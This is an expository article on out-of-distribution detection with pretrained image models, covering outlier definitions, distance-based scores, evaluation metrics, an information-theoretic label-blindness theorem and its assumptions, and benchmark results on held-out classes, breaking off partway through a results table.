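# Out-of-distribution detection with pretrained models when outliers resemble training data

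## The task of detecting outliers that resemble the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning system was trained to handle. An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for seven skin diseases will therefore return one of the seven for a picture of an eighth disease or of a bicycle, sometimes with high confidence. A detector runs alongside the classifier and either accepts its answer or rejects the input. Inputs from the known classes are called in-distribution (ID) data, and inputs the detector should reject are called outliers, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

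Many detectors now start from a pretrained model, a large network that learned from a broad collection of images before anyone chose the task's classes. With such a model, the bicycle is easy to detect. The eighth disease is much harder because its pictures show the same kind of skin under the same kind of lamp as the training pictures and differ only in the disease.

### What makes an input an outlier

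The definition turns on the label. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, number the known classes from 1 to K and the outlier classes from K+1 to K+O, so that the two sets have no member in common:

$$\mathcal{Y}_{in}=\{1,\dots,K\},\qquad \mathcal{Y}_{out}=\{K+1,\dots,K+O\},\qquad \mathcal{Y}_{in}\cap\mathcal{Y}_{out}=\emptyset$$

An input $x$ with true label $y$ is an outlier exactly when $y\notin\mathcal{Y}_{in}$, regardless of its appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, states explicitly that a blurred photograph of a dog stays in-distribution for a classifier that has a dog class. A photograph whose label is outside $\mathcal{Y}_{in}$ is an outlier even if it is sharp and the scene is familiar.

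The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a broader definition, which also counts a dog as out-of-distribution if its breed is missing from the training set and it looks very different from the training dogs. Flagging such a dog may be useful, but doing so mixes two kinds of change that Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) separate in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*: semantic shift, a change in which classes occur, and covariate shift, a change in how the inputs look. Only semantic shift produces outliers in the sense used here.

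*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) restricts labels to those that some function, possibly a human annotator, could assign from $x$ alone. The image therefore contains the information needed to detect the outlier. If a detector misses it, that information was lost or unused somewhere between the image and the decision.

Researchers sort outliers by how similar they are to the training data. Far outliers come from a plainly different kind of data, such as a handwritten digit submitted to a classifier of chest X-rays. Near outliers come from a different but similar dataset. The standard example is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes of everyday things. A model that classifies CIFAR-100 images has to reject the horses and airplanes of CIFAR-10. This is hard for people too. When Fort and colleagues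 tried it, they correctly ordered a random pair of images, one from each dataset, about 96% of the time.

Adjacent outliers resemble the training data even more closely because they are held-out classes of the same dataset. In a dataset of facial expressions, the same face may appear once with an expression from the training classes and once with an expression that the experimenter removed. A detector therefore cannot identify the outlier from the camera, the crop or the person.

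Papers define "near" outliers in different ways. Zhang and colleagues sort datasets into near and far groups by content when CIFAR is the known data, but by measured difficulty for ImageNet, because its thousand classes are too varied to judge by content. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines nearness by distance in a model's feature space. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes several distances from the features of one pretrained model, CLIP, and uses a clustering algorithm to form near, middle and far groups. When nearness is measured in these ways, it depends partly on the model used, which makes it awkward to use in explaining that model's errors. Adjacency avoids this problem because it depends only on how someone split the classes.

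Splitting a dataset by class is also an old idea. The neighbouring field of open-set recognition, as Wang and colleagues describe it, has always tested on unseen categories, while work on out-of-distribution detection has mostly tested on other datasets. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which set the modern baseline for detection, included a few splits by class. In one, a text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested on 5 others ordered 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10 images paired with photographs of scenes.

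*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) calls a training set single-domain when all its classes share one coherent visual context, such as a sensor or a style. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) calls an outlier in-domain if it shares that context and out-of-domain if it does not. For a model that learned the classes "Residential" and "Industrial" from satellite images, a satellite image of a forest is in-domain and a photo of a street number is out-of-domain. Adjacent outliers are always in-domain. For a single-domain task, the near outliers in the usual benchmarks are out-of-domain, which makes them much easier to detect.

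### From pretraining to a threshold

A detector built on a pretrained model starts with a large network, the backbone, that has already been trained on a broad collection of images. For each input $x$, the backbone's output just before its final layer is a vector $z=f(x)$, often with several hundred coordinates, called the input's representation or features. The detector's builder runs the in-distribution training images through the backbone and stores the resulting vectors, or summary statistics of them.

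The builder can leave the backbone's weights unchanged and use its features as they are, or add a linear head, a single layer of weights that maps $z$ to one number per known class and is trained on the labelled in-distribution images. The builder can also fine-tune, which means training the whole network further on those images. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a vision transformer (a common image architecture) on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and then extracted its features.

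Whatever the choice, a formula then turns the features or class outputs into a single score, and a threshold on that score determines whether to accept the input. The builder normally sets the threshold using only in-distribution data, for example to accept 95% of it, because nobody knows in advance which outliers will appear.

Backbones can be trained on class labels, captions, or images alone. Fort and colleagues used a transformer trained to classify the images in ImageNet-21k, a very large labelled collection. CLIP, the best-known backbone trained on captions, learned to match images with their captions from 400 million image-text pairs. Self-supervised backbones learn without labels, using a training task derived from the images themselves. In the contrastive version, the computer makes two altered copies of every image, by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give the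 two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. DINO and its successor DINOv2 are widely used backbones trained with another self-supervised method.

### Three basic scores

The scores below all follow the convention that a higher number means a more anomalous input.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability of Hendrycks and Gimpel. It needs a classifier with weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each known class $c$, and it takes the probability of the likeliest class:

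$$p(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top z+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top z+b_{c'})},\qquad s_{MSP}(x)=1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)$$

If a three-class head outputs 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the score is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The probabilities sum to one over the known classes, which leaves none for "none of these". An outlier therefore scores high only if the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, and often it is not. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The score also cannot be computed from frozen features alone. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, had to leave it out of their tests of pretrained models without fine-tuning because those models had never learned to output probabilities for the classes being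 tested.

Distance scores work on the features directly. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $z$ lies from a centre, counting a step in each direction relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use one centre per class. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the scatter of the training features around their own class means, and score an input by its distance to the closest class:

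$$s_{class}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The version without class means replaces these with one global mean $\mu_0$ and the covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all training features around it:

$$s_{global}(x)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

For example, suppose two known classes centre on −5 and +5 along a single feature, each with variance 1, and an outlier has the value 0. Its class-based score is 25, which is very anomalous. But the global mean is 0 and the global variance is 26, so its global score is 0. A typical member of a known class has a global score of 25/26, or about 0.96. The outlier therefore looks more normal than nearly everything in the training set under the global score.

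The choice between the class-based and global covariance hardly seems to matter for far outliers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, compared the two versions on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with street-view house numbers as outliers, and both ordered 93.92% of pairs correctly. House numbers differ from all the known classes in directions where those classes barely vary, and the global covariance captures those directions as well as the class-based one does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to outliers that lie among the known classes, where close outliers are the most likely to be.

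The k-nearest-neighbour score does away with centres. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, sort the stored training vectors by their distance from the test vector, and take the distance to the k-th:

$$\bar z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2},\qquad s_{kNN}(x)=\lVert \bar z-\bar z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The formula uses no labels and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. In the one-feature example, nearest-neighbour distance without the rescaling would catch the outlier at 0, because hardly any training points lie near it. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found across 44 models that the rescaling also improves Mahalanobis scores, because the lengths of raw feature vectors vary too much for the Gaussian assumption behind the distance.

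### The two places where labels enter

Labels can shape a detector at two points. Pretraining labels are the class names or captions from which the backbone learned, before it met the task. In-distribution labels are the classes of the task itself, and they define what counts as an outlier. They can come in through fine-tuning, a linear head or the class means of a score. The two are independent of each other, so every combination is possible:

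| Backbone learned from | With in-distribution labels | Without in-distribution labels |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | The ImageNet-21k transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | The same transformer, frozen, with nearest-neighbour distance |
| Captions | Frozen CLIP features with class means, as in Ren and colleagues | Frozen CLIP features with one global mean |
| No labels | The DINO transformer that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Contrastive features with distances to cluster centres |

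The bottom right cell describes the method in *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021), which trains a network on unlabelled in-distribution images, groups the features with a clustering algorithm, and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster to detect outliers. *SSD* calls a detector unsupervised if it uses no in-distribution labels. That definition would cover the whole right-hand column, including detectors whose backbone was pretrained with labels for thousands of classes. Here, an unlabelled detector is one that uses neither in-distribution labels nor labels in pretraining. CLIP also allows a case between the columns, in which the builder supplies the names of the known classes as text but no labelled images.

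In-distribution labels specify which differences from the training data make an image an outlier, and no backbone can replace them in this role. Suppose the training images show Ann and Ben, each looking happy in some images and sad in others. Of two new images, one shows Ann looking angry and the other shows Carl looking happy. The image of Ann is the outlier if the task is to recognise expressions, but the image of Carl is the outlier if the task is to recognise people. A detector without in-distribution labels gives each image the same score in both tasks, so it cannot identify the outlier correctly in both, even if its features capture person and expression perfectly.

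*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features trained with and without in-distribution labels, using the same nearest-neighbour score for both. The features trained with labels usually gave better detection.

### Measuring a detector

Papers on this task often report two metrics. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier gets a more anomalous score than a random in-distribution input. The percentages of correctly ordered pairs above are AUROCs. The FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%.

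Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five outliers have the scores 6.5, 15.5, 18.5, 21 and 25. The outliers outscore 6, 15, 18, 20 and 20 of the in-distribution inputs, respectively. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 79 of the 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, and the AUROC is 79%. To accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20, so it lies between 19 and 20. Three of the five outliers fall below it, so the FPR95 is 60%.

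A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will reject outliers. If all five outliers scored 18.5, each would score higher than 18 of the 20 in-distribution inputs. The AUROC would be 90%, but the detector would accept all five outliers.

Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so their figures may not be comparable. Sun and colleagues treat in-distribution data as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. In the worked example, the detector would have to catch all five outliers, which means rejecting everything above 6.5. That includes 14 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 70%. The AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, and is the safer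 figure for comparing papers.

On real data, detection performance depends heavily on the kind of outlier. Sun and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector had an average FPR95 of 11% on five sets of textures, scenes and house numbers, and 39% on CIFAR-100. Held-out classes can be much harder to detect. Yang, Kar and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour score to frozen DINOv2 features on ten single-domain datasets. The AUROC averaged 99.6% for out-of-domain outliers and 65.1% for held-out classes from the same dataset.

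### The open question

Yang, Kar and colleagues attribute the 65.1% to features that hold too little information about the classes of such a narrow domain. That may be right, but a poor score does not establish it, because the detector may be making poor use of plentiful information in the features. They concede this possibility for a different kind of information.

Yang, Yu and Desell proved that detectors trained without labels can lack all information about the in-distribution labels, which they call label blindness. This happens when the training objective depends only on parts of the input that are independent of those labels and the learned representation is ideally compressed. They write that their theory does not extend to pretraining with labels, but in their experiments a detector built on caption pretraining also did poorly on unseen facial expressions, and they describe the failure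 as similar.

When a model pretrained with labels misses a close outlier, such as a face with an unseen expression, the cause may differ from the one that Yang, Yu and Desell proved for detectors built without labels. The model's features may lack information about the expression, as their theorem describes. The features may also contain that information, but the score may give it too little weight relative to everything else that varies between faces. Or the detector may never have received the in-distribution labels that make expression the thing to check. If the information is missing from $z$, no score or linear head on those features can recover it, so the backbone has to change. If $z$ contains it, a better score or a few labelled images might be enough.

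## The label-blindness theorem and its assumptions

Yang, Yu and Desell state their result using information theory, which measures in bits how much information one quantity gives about another. The argument needs only a few definitions.

### Entropy, mutual information and sufficiency

The entropy of a label $y$ is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the image:

$$H(y)=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

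A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and seven equally common facial expressions have $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits. The conditional entropy $H(y\mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $z$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(z;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid z)$$

The mutual information between $z$ and $y$ is zero exactly when they are independent. Suppose half the faces in a collection are happy and half are sad, and a feature indicates the correct expression for 90% of the faces in each group. Knowing the feature reduces the uncertainty about the expression from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the feature carries 0.53 bits of information about the expression. A backbone computes $z$ from the image $x$ alone, so $z$ can never carry more information about the label $y$ than $x$ does.

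Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, call a representation sufficient for $y$ if $I(x;y\mid z)=0$. This means that for someone who already knows $z$, the image adds nothing about $y$. An exact copy of the image is sufficient for every label, so sufficiency alone doesn't force a network to discard anything. They also split what $z$ retains about the image into two parts:

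$$I(x;z)=\underbrace{I(x;z\mid y)}_{\text{superfluous}}+\underbrace{I(z;y)}_{\text{predictive}}$$

A minimal sufficient representation is one that can be computed from any other sufficient representation, so it contains as little superfluous information as possible. The information bottleneck is a training goal that favours such representations. Its loss penalises everything that $z$ retains about the image and rewards what $z$ retains about the task, with a constant $\beta$ as the exchange rate:

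$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y)$$

Suppose a collection shows four people equally often, each of them happy in half of their pictures and sad in the other half. Ignoring everything else in the pictures, an image then holds 2 bits about the person and 1 bit about the expression. If the task is to name the person, the possible representations have these losses:

| What $z$ encodes | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y)$ | Loss |
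|---|---|---|---|
| Person and expression | 3 | 2 | $3-2\beta$ |
| Person only | 2 | 2 | $2-2\beta$ |
| Expression only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping the expression lowers the loss by 1 for any $\beta$. When $\beta$ is below 1, a representation that encodes nothing has the lowest loss, so the theorem requires sufficiency as a separate condition.

### The theorem, the lemma and the corollary

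Yang, Yu and Desell call the training task of a network without labels its surrogate task, and they write $y_1$ for the answer. The network might, for example, have to predict the angle by which a computer rotated each picture. They assume that the image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_1$ fully determines $y_1$. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns any representation $z$ that is sufficient for $y_1$ and minimises $I(x_1x_2;z)-\beta I(z;y_1)$. Every such representation satisfies

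$$I(x_2;z)=0$$

The proof compares the losses of sufficient representations, which all carry all the available information about $y_1$ and therefore have the same reward term. Yang, Yu and Desell also assume that the network is deterministic, so $I(x;z)$ equals $H(z)$. The best sufficient representation is therefore the one with the least entropy. A sufficient representation must have at least $H(y_1)$ bits of entropy, and $z=y_1$ has exactly that many.

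A representation of that size can depend only on $x_1$. If it depended only on $x_2$, it would be independent of $y_1$ and so not sufficient. If it depended on both parts, some of its entropy would go to $x_2$, leaving too little for $y_1$.

A shorter argument gives a stronger result. At the minimum, $H(z)=I(z;y_1)$, so $H(z\mid y_1)=0$ and the answer to the surrogate task determines $z$. The representation therefore also loses everything in $x_1$ that the task doesn't require. If the task is to distinguish four angles of rotation, an ideally compressed representation holds 2 bits, which encode only the angle.

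Detectors are trained only on the in-distribution classes, and selecting images this way might bring label information into the training. Lemma 3.2 rules this out when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, because selecting images by $x_2$ then leaves the distribution of $x_1$ unchanged. For example, if each person in a collection looks angry in the same fraction of their photos, removing the angry photos leaves the same mix of people.

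Corollary 3.3 combines the two results. If the class label $y_2$ depends only on $x_2$, the learned representation has $I(x_2;z)=0$ and $I(y_2;z)=0$, whichever classes the builder trains on. Yang, Yu and Desell call this strict label blindness and conclude that no detector built on such features can separate the training classes from the rest.

### Features that encode identity only

Suppose Ann appears in 50% of a collection's pictures, Ben in 30% and Carl in 20%, and these shares are the same among happy, sad and angry faces. The builder trains on the happy and sad faces, so the angry ones are outliers. The features encode only who is in the picture.

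Any score computed from these features gives each person a single number. It might be 1 for Ann, 2 for Ben and 3 for Carl, because rarer people have fewer stored neighbours. These scores then occur in 50%, 30% and 20% of the pictures with known expressions, and in the same shares of the angry ones. A random angry face scores higher than a random known one in 31% of pairs, lower in 31%, and the same in 38%. The AUROC, which counts each tie as half, is therefore 50%.

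Different numbers, a different distance or a linear head would give the same result because the two groups have identical distributions of $z$. Any threshold therefore accepts the same share of the angry faces as of the known faces.

A detector with these features may still catch a picture of a car, because the network may map it to a vector far from all the stored ones. Yang, Yu and Desell trained a contrastive detector on faces and measured an AUROC of 99.7% with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers. They point out that common benchmarks can hide label blindness in this way, since the outliers come from a different dataset and differ from the training data in many ways besides the label.

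The same features would work well for recognising people. Label blindness therefore depends on the set of labels as well as the representation, so examining the representation alone cannot establish it.

### When a little information remains

Real features are seldom exactly independent of a label. Yang, Yu and Desell call the case $I(z;y)\approx 0$ approximate label blindness, and they analyse it with Fano's inequality, a standard bound on how well anyone can guess a label from limited information. Let $P_e$ be the probability of guessing wrongly from $z$, let $|\mathcal{Y}|$ be the number of possible labels, and let $H_b(P_e)$ be the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$. Then

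$$H_b(P_e)+P_e\log_2(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)\;\ge\;H(y)-I(z;y)$$

A detector has to guess a label with two values, known or unseen. In a test set with equal numbers of each, $H(y)$ is 1 bit and the logarithm is zero, which leaves

$$H_b(P_e)\ge 1-I(z;y)$$

| Information about known or unseen, in bits | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% |

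The bound holds for every method of guessing, including one trained on labelled outliers, and it also limits the AUROC. If the features carry 0.1 bit of information about which inputs are outliers, no threshold has an average error below 31.6%. The share of outliers that any threshold rejects can therefore exceed the share of known inputs it rejects by at most 1 − 2 × 0.316, or 0.368. The AUROC can then be at most 1 − 2 × 0.316², or 80%. If a detector reaches an AUROC of 85% on a balanced test, its features must carry more than 0.1 bit of this information.

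Fano's inequality limits how well any detector can do when the features carry little information about whether an input is an outlier, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular score will work when they carry a lot. In the earlier example with known classes centred on −5 and +5 and outliers around 0, the single feature carries nearly the full bit, yet the global Mahalanobis score has an AUROC close to zero.

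Both papers on the subject at some point make the reverse inference, from poor detection to low label information. Yang, Yu and Desell write that a representation probably contains little label information when an unlabelled detector does no better than guessing. Yang, Kar and colleagues write in their theory section that poor detection implies low information, but they correct this in their discussion section. Poor detection gives only a low lower bound on the information, and the actual amount could be anything above it.

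### Independence of the label from the training task

The theorem assumes that the class label depends only on a part of the image that is independent of whatever the training task uses. Real photo collections may not meet this condition. Suppose Ann is happy in 80% of her pictures and Ben in 20% of his, and each has the same number of pictures. Features that encode only the person then carry 0.28 bits about whether a face is happy or sad. If happy faces are the known class, a score that rates Ben's pictures as more anomalous has an AUROC of 80%, although the features contain nothing about mouths or eyebrows. The dependence helps the detector here, but it would not help if Ben were happy as often as Ann.

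The condition is harder to judge for contrastive learning, in which the network has to match the two altered copies of each image. Suppose a training batch has one picture of each combination of the four people and two expressions in the collection. If the features encode only the person, two candidates remain for the matching copy, and the network picks the right one half the time. If they also encode the expression, the network can always pick the right one. Expression therefore helps determine the answer to the surrogate task, so it belongs to $x_1$ and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

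Federici and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose the alterations leave all the label information in each copy, so that $I(t(x);y)=I(x;y)$ for every alteration $t$. If a representation of one copy retains everything that the two copies share, then it also retains everything the image contains about the label:

$$I(z;y)=I(x;y)$$

Recolouring a photograph leaves a smile visible, so features that met this condition would be sufficient for expression even though nobody had labelled the expressions. Cropping can break the condition, because if one copy shows only Ann's forehead, the two copies may share no information about her expression. The network can then discard expression without losing anything the copies share.

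Yang, Yu and Desell reply that a network trained without labels discards whatever is irrelevant to its own objective, with or without assumptions about altered copies. This is consistent with the result of Federici and colleagues, but it does not settle whether expression is irrelevant to a contrastive objective. In principle, expression is relevant whenever two pictures differ in little else.

In practice the benefit may be tiny. To find the matching copy among 512 images, a network needs only enough detail to rule out the other 511. If identity, hair, pose and background together supply 16 bits that vary evenly across the collection, the chance that any of the other 511 images shares all 16 is below 1%. A network could then perform almost perfectly on its training task without encoding expression. Whether it encodes expression anyway would depend on the images, the alterations and the course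 of training. It should be more likely to do so if the collection has many pictures of each person than if nearly every picture shows somebody new.

The assumption is far more plausible for the rotation task, because the position of the chin relative to the forehead shows a face's angle whether the face is happy or angry.

### Compression in trained networks

The theorem describes the representation with the lowest possible bottleneck loss, but actual networks train on other losses, such as classification error. Yang, Yu and Desell consider compression generally applicable to deep networks, citing experiments published in 2017 by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby that measured $I(x;z)$ and $I(z;y)$ in each layer of a small network during training. Both quantities rose at first, as the network fitted its data. Then $I(x;z)$ fell during a much longer phase, as if the network were discarding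 information the task didn't need. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) calls this second phase surprising because nothing in the training procedure explicitly encouraged compression.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and obtained the same pattern. The network had to sort 4,096 equally likely inputs into two classes. Its units used the tanh function, whose output levels off near −1 and +1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with the commonly used ReLU function, max(0, x), $I(x;z)$ rose throughout training. Larger networks for handwritten digits showed the same contrast, except in the final classification layer.

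They traced the contrast to how the experimenters measured information. The network computes a continuous $z$ from a continuous $x$ with no randomness, so the information is generally infinite without bins or added noise. To get a finite number, the original experiment sorted each unit's output into 30 bins. Training tends to enlarge the weights, and with large weights a tanh unit outputs a value close to −1 or +1 for nearly every input. Almost all the outputs then land in the two outermost bins, and the measured information falls to about 1 bit per unit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive outputs over more values.

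In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed that for a finite set of inputs and an activation function like tanh, the true value of $I(x;z)$ is constant for practically any setting of the weights. With 4,096 inputs it is 12 bits throughout training, because the network can encode the input in arbitrarily fine differences between its outputs. They found that the bins had actually been measuring clustering, in which the network places inputs of the same class closer together during training. When they added a little noise to every unit, the information became finite and fell as the clusters tightened.

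Later measurements conflict. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found compression in networks whose units don't level off, but its extent varied with the type of unit and the random starting weights. Penalising large weights increased compression. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review by Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent. Yang, Yu and Desell cite this review for their premise that self-supervised algorithms seek a minimal sufficient representation.

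Mathematically, networks without randomness are hardly ever strictly label-blind, because traces of the expression survive in the decimals of $z$. But these traces are of little use to a detector, because larger differences between faces swamp them in a nearest-neighbour distance, and a linear head trained on a limited number of examples can't reliably find them. Claims about the information in a network's features therefore need to specify a noise level or a method of reading the features out. That choice determines which information counts as lost by the network and which counts as ignored by the score.

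The dispute also concerns $I(x;z)$, whereas label blindness requires $I(x_2;z)$ to vanish, which can happen while $I(x;z)$ grows. Saxe and colleagues tested the distinction with a linear network that had 30 inputs relevant to its task and 70 irrelevant ones. They computed the information as though the features contained a fixed amount of noise. The total information about the input showed no compression, but information about the irrelevant inputs rose early in training and then fell. This result is the best support in the dispute for the mechanism behind label blindness, although the network was very simple and label blindness requires a fall to zero, which is much stronger than a decline.

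A test with faces gave the opposite result. In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 28,709 photographs to identify 1,503 people. They froze its weights, trained a linear readout on its features to label seven expressions in a separate dataset, and tested the readout on a held-out camera angle. Each of the 70 people in that dataset posed with every expression, so identity and expression were independent by design. The network's features could still be used to label expressions. Likewise, in a network trained on expressions, a readout for identity became more accurate from layer to layer.

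Schwartz and colleagues trained the first network with identity labels, but this doesn't matter here because the theorem's proof doesn't depend on the surrogate task being unlabeled. Their result shows that a network trained on identity can retain information about expression. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the network was far from meeting the theorem's conditions. It correctly identified only 26.5% of people in new photographs, so its features may not have been sufficient for identity.

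The detector that separated faces from CIFAR-10 pictures is further evidence that compression was incomplete. All its training images were faces, so being a face could not distinguish one training image from another, and an ideally compressed representation would have dropped that property. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove this for networks trained with class labels on a single-domain dataset. Yet a threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of the faces accepted only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, an average error of 2.55%. By Fano's inequality, the features carried at least 0.83 of the 1 bit needed to separate equal numbers of faces and CIFAR-10 pictures.

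Yang, Kar and colleagues concede that full compression may not occur in practice, for instance when a network has more parameters than it needs. They maintain that some compression always occurs, so that $I(x;z)<H(x)$. This weaker premise implies the no-free-generalization theorem of Federici and colleagues, but not the label-blindness theorem. Under the no-free-generalization theorem, any representation that discards information about a discrete input is useless for predicting some label that can be predicted from the input. The proof constructs such a label from the discarded information.

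Yang, Yu and Desell present their theorem as an advance on this one because it identifies the lost labels in advance, as those independent of the training task. Without full compression, we can only be certain that some label is lost, and it may be one that nobody would want to predict. For example, a network could encode everything in a photograph, including the person and the expression, except the last binary digit of one pixel's brightness. If that digit is random, the network is strictly blind to the label "odd or even" for that pixel's brightness, but it can still recognise every angry face.

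## How detectors built without labels perform on held-out classes

Yang, Yu and Desell designed a benchmark to check whether detectors built without labels lose information about the labels people care about. Their corollary applies to any choice of training classes, so they chose the classes at random and averaged the results.

### The Adjacent OOD benchmark

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 25% of a dataset's classes at random and treat them as outliers.
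2. Train a network on images of the remaining classes only.
3. Score test images from both groups and compute the AUROC and FPR95.
4. Repeat for three random splits and average the results.

The Faces dataset has 28,709 training and 7,178 test images of seven expressions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Holding out a quarter of the classes therefore means holding out one or two expressions per split. Stanford Cars has 196 classes, each a make, model and year, with about 42 training images per class. Food-101 has 101 dishes, with 750 training and 250 test images of each. Yang, Yu and Desell resized all the images to 64 × 64 pixels.

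Two of the three label-free training methods tested were SimCLR and rotation prediction. SimCLR is a contrastive method, which here used copies of images altered by rotation, flipping, cropping and colour changes. Both methods were used to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, whose features were scored by nearest-neighbour distance and by Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all the training features.

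The third method, diffusion inpainting, works on the image instead of a feature vector. A generative model trained on the in-distribution images fills in half the squares of an 8 × 8 checkerboard from the other half. The score is the difference between the original and filled-in images, on the theory that the model will reconstruct unfamiliar content badly. Yang, Yu and Desell measured this difference pixel by pixel with mean squared error (MSE) and also with LPIPS, a perceptual distance computed with another trained network.

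The baseline for comparison is the maximum softmax probability of a ResNet-50 trained on the in-distribution labels. The table gives each AUROC with its reported spread, then the FPR95 in brackets, all in per cent.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, softmax | 70.8 ± 0.3 (88.2) | 69.2 ± 0.9 (88.8) | 78.8 ± 1.2 (81.1) |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0 ± 4.2 (95.0) | 52.5 ± 0.4 (94.0) | 61.1 ± 2.8 (91.6) |
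| SimCLR, Mahalanobis | 55.0 ± 4.5 (95.1) | 52.7 ± 0.7 (93.7) | 64.4 ± 0.8 (89.3) |
| Rotation, nearest neighbour | 46.1 ± 2.5 (95.8) | 51.1 ± 0.6 (94.8) | 49.7 ± 3.8 (94.9) |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis | 46.6 ± 3.0 (95.7) | 50.7 ± 1.9 (95.0) | 50.7 ± 3.6 (94.9) |
| Diffusion, LPIPS | 54.7 ± 4.6 (94.2) | 53.8 ± 1.8 (93.9) | 52.9 ± 2.2 (94.4) |
| Diffusion, MSE | 55.3 ± 2.2 (94.2) | 51.6 ± 1.6 (94.4) | 52.5 ± 3.4 (94.2) |

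On Faces and Cars, every unlabelled detector is close to guessing. SimCLR does somewhat better on Food, but still falls well short of the supervised detector. (The experiment also included CLIPN, a detector pretrained on captions, which did well on Cars and Food but not on Faces.)

The supervised detector is better in every column, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known expressions, it still accepts 88.2% of the unseen ones. It rejects about 12 unseen expressions in 100, where random guessing would reject 5. In later work on single-domain datasets, Yang, Kar and colleagues also found high FPR95s for held-out classes, 61.8% for a pretrained network fine-tuned with labels and 79.7% for frozen DINOv2 features.

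### The same detectors on easier outliers

A contrastive detector, SimCLR with nearest-neighbour distance, separated faces from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.7%. Its AUROC was 98.1% on Cars and 99.8% on Food. When the outliers were CIFAR-100 images instead, its AUROC was between 99.2% and 99.7% on all three datasets.

Held-out classes are not always so hard, either. Yang, Yu and Desell also split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by class:

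| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, softmax | 85.3 ± 5.9 (73.0) | 78.3 ± 0.9 (80.9) |
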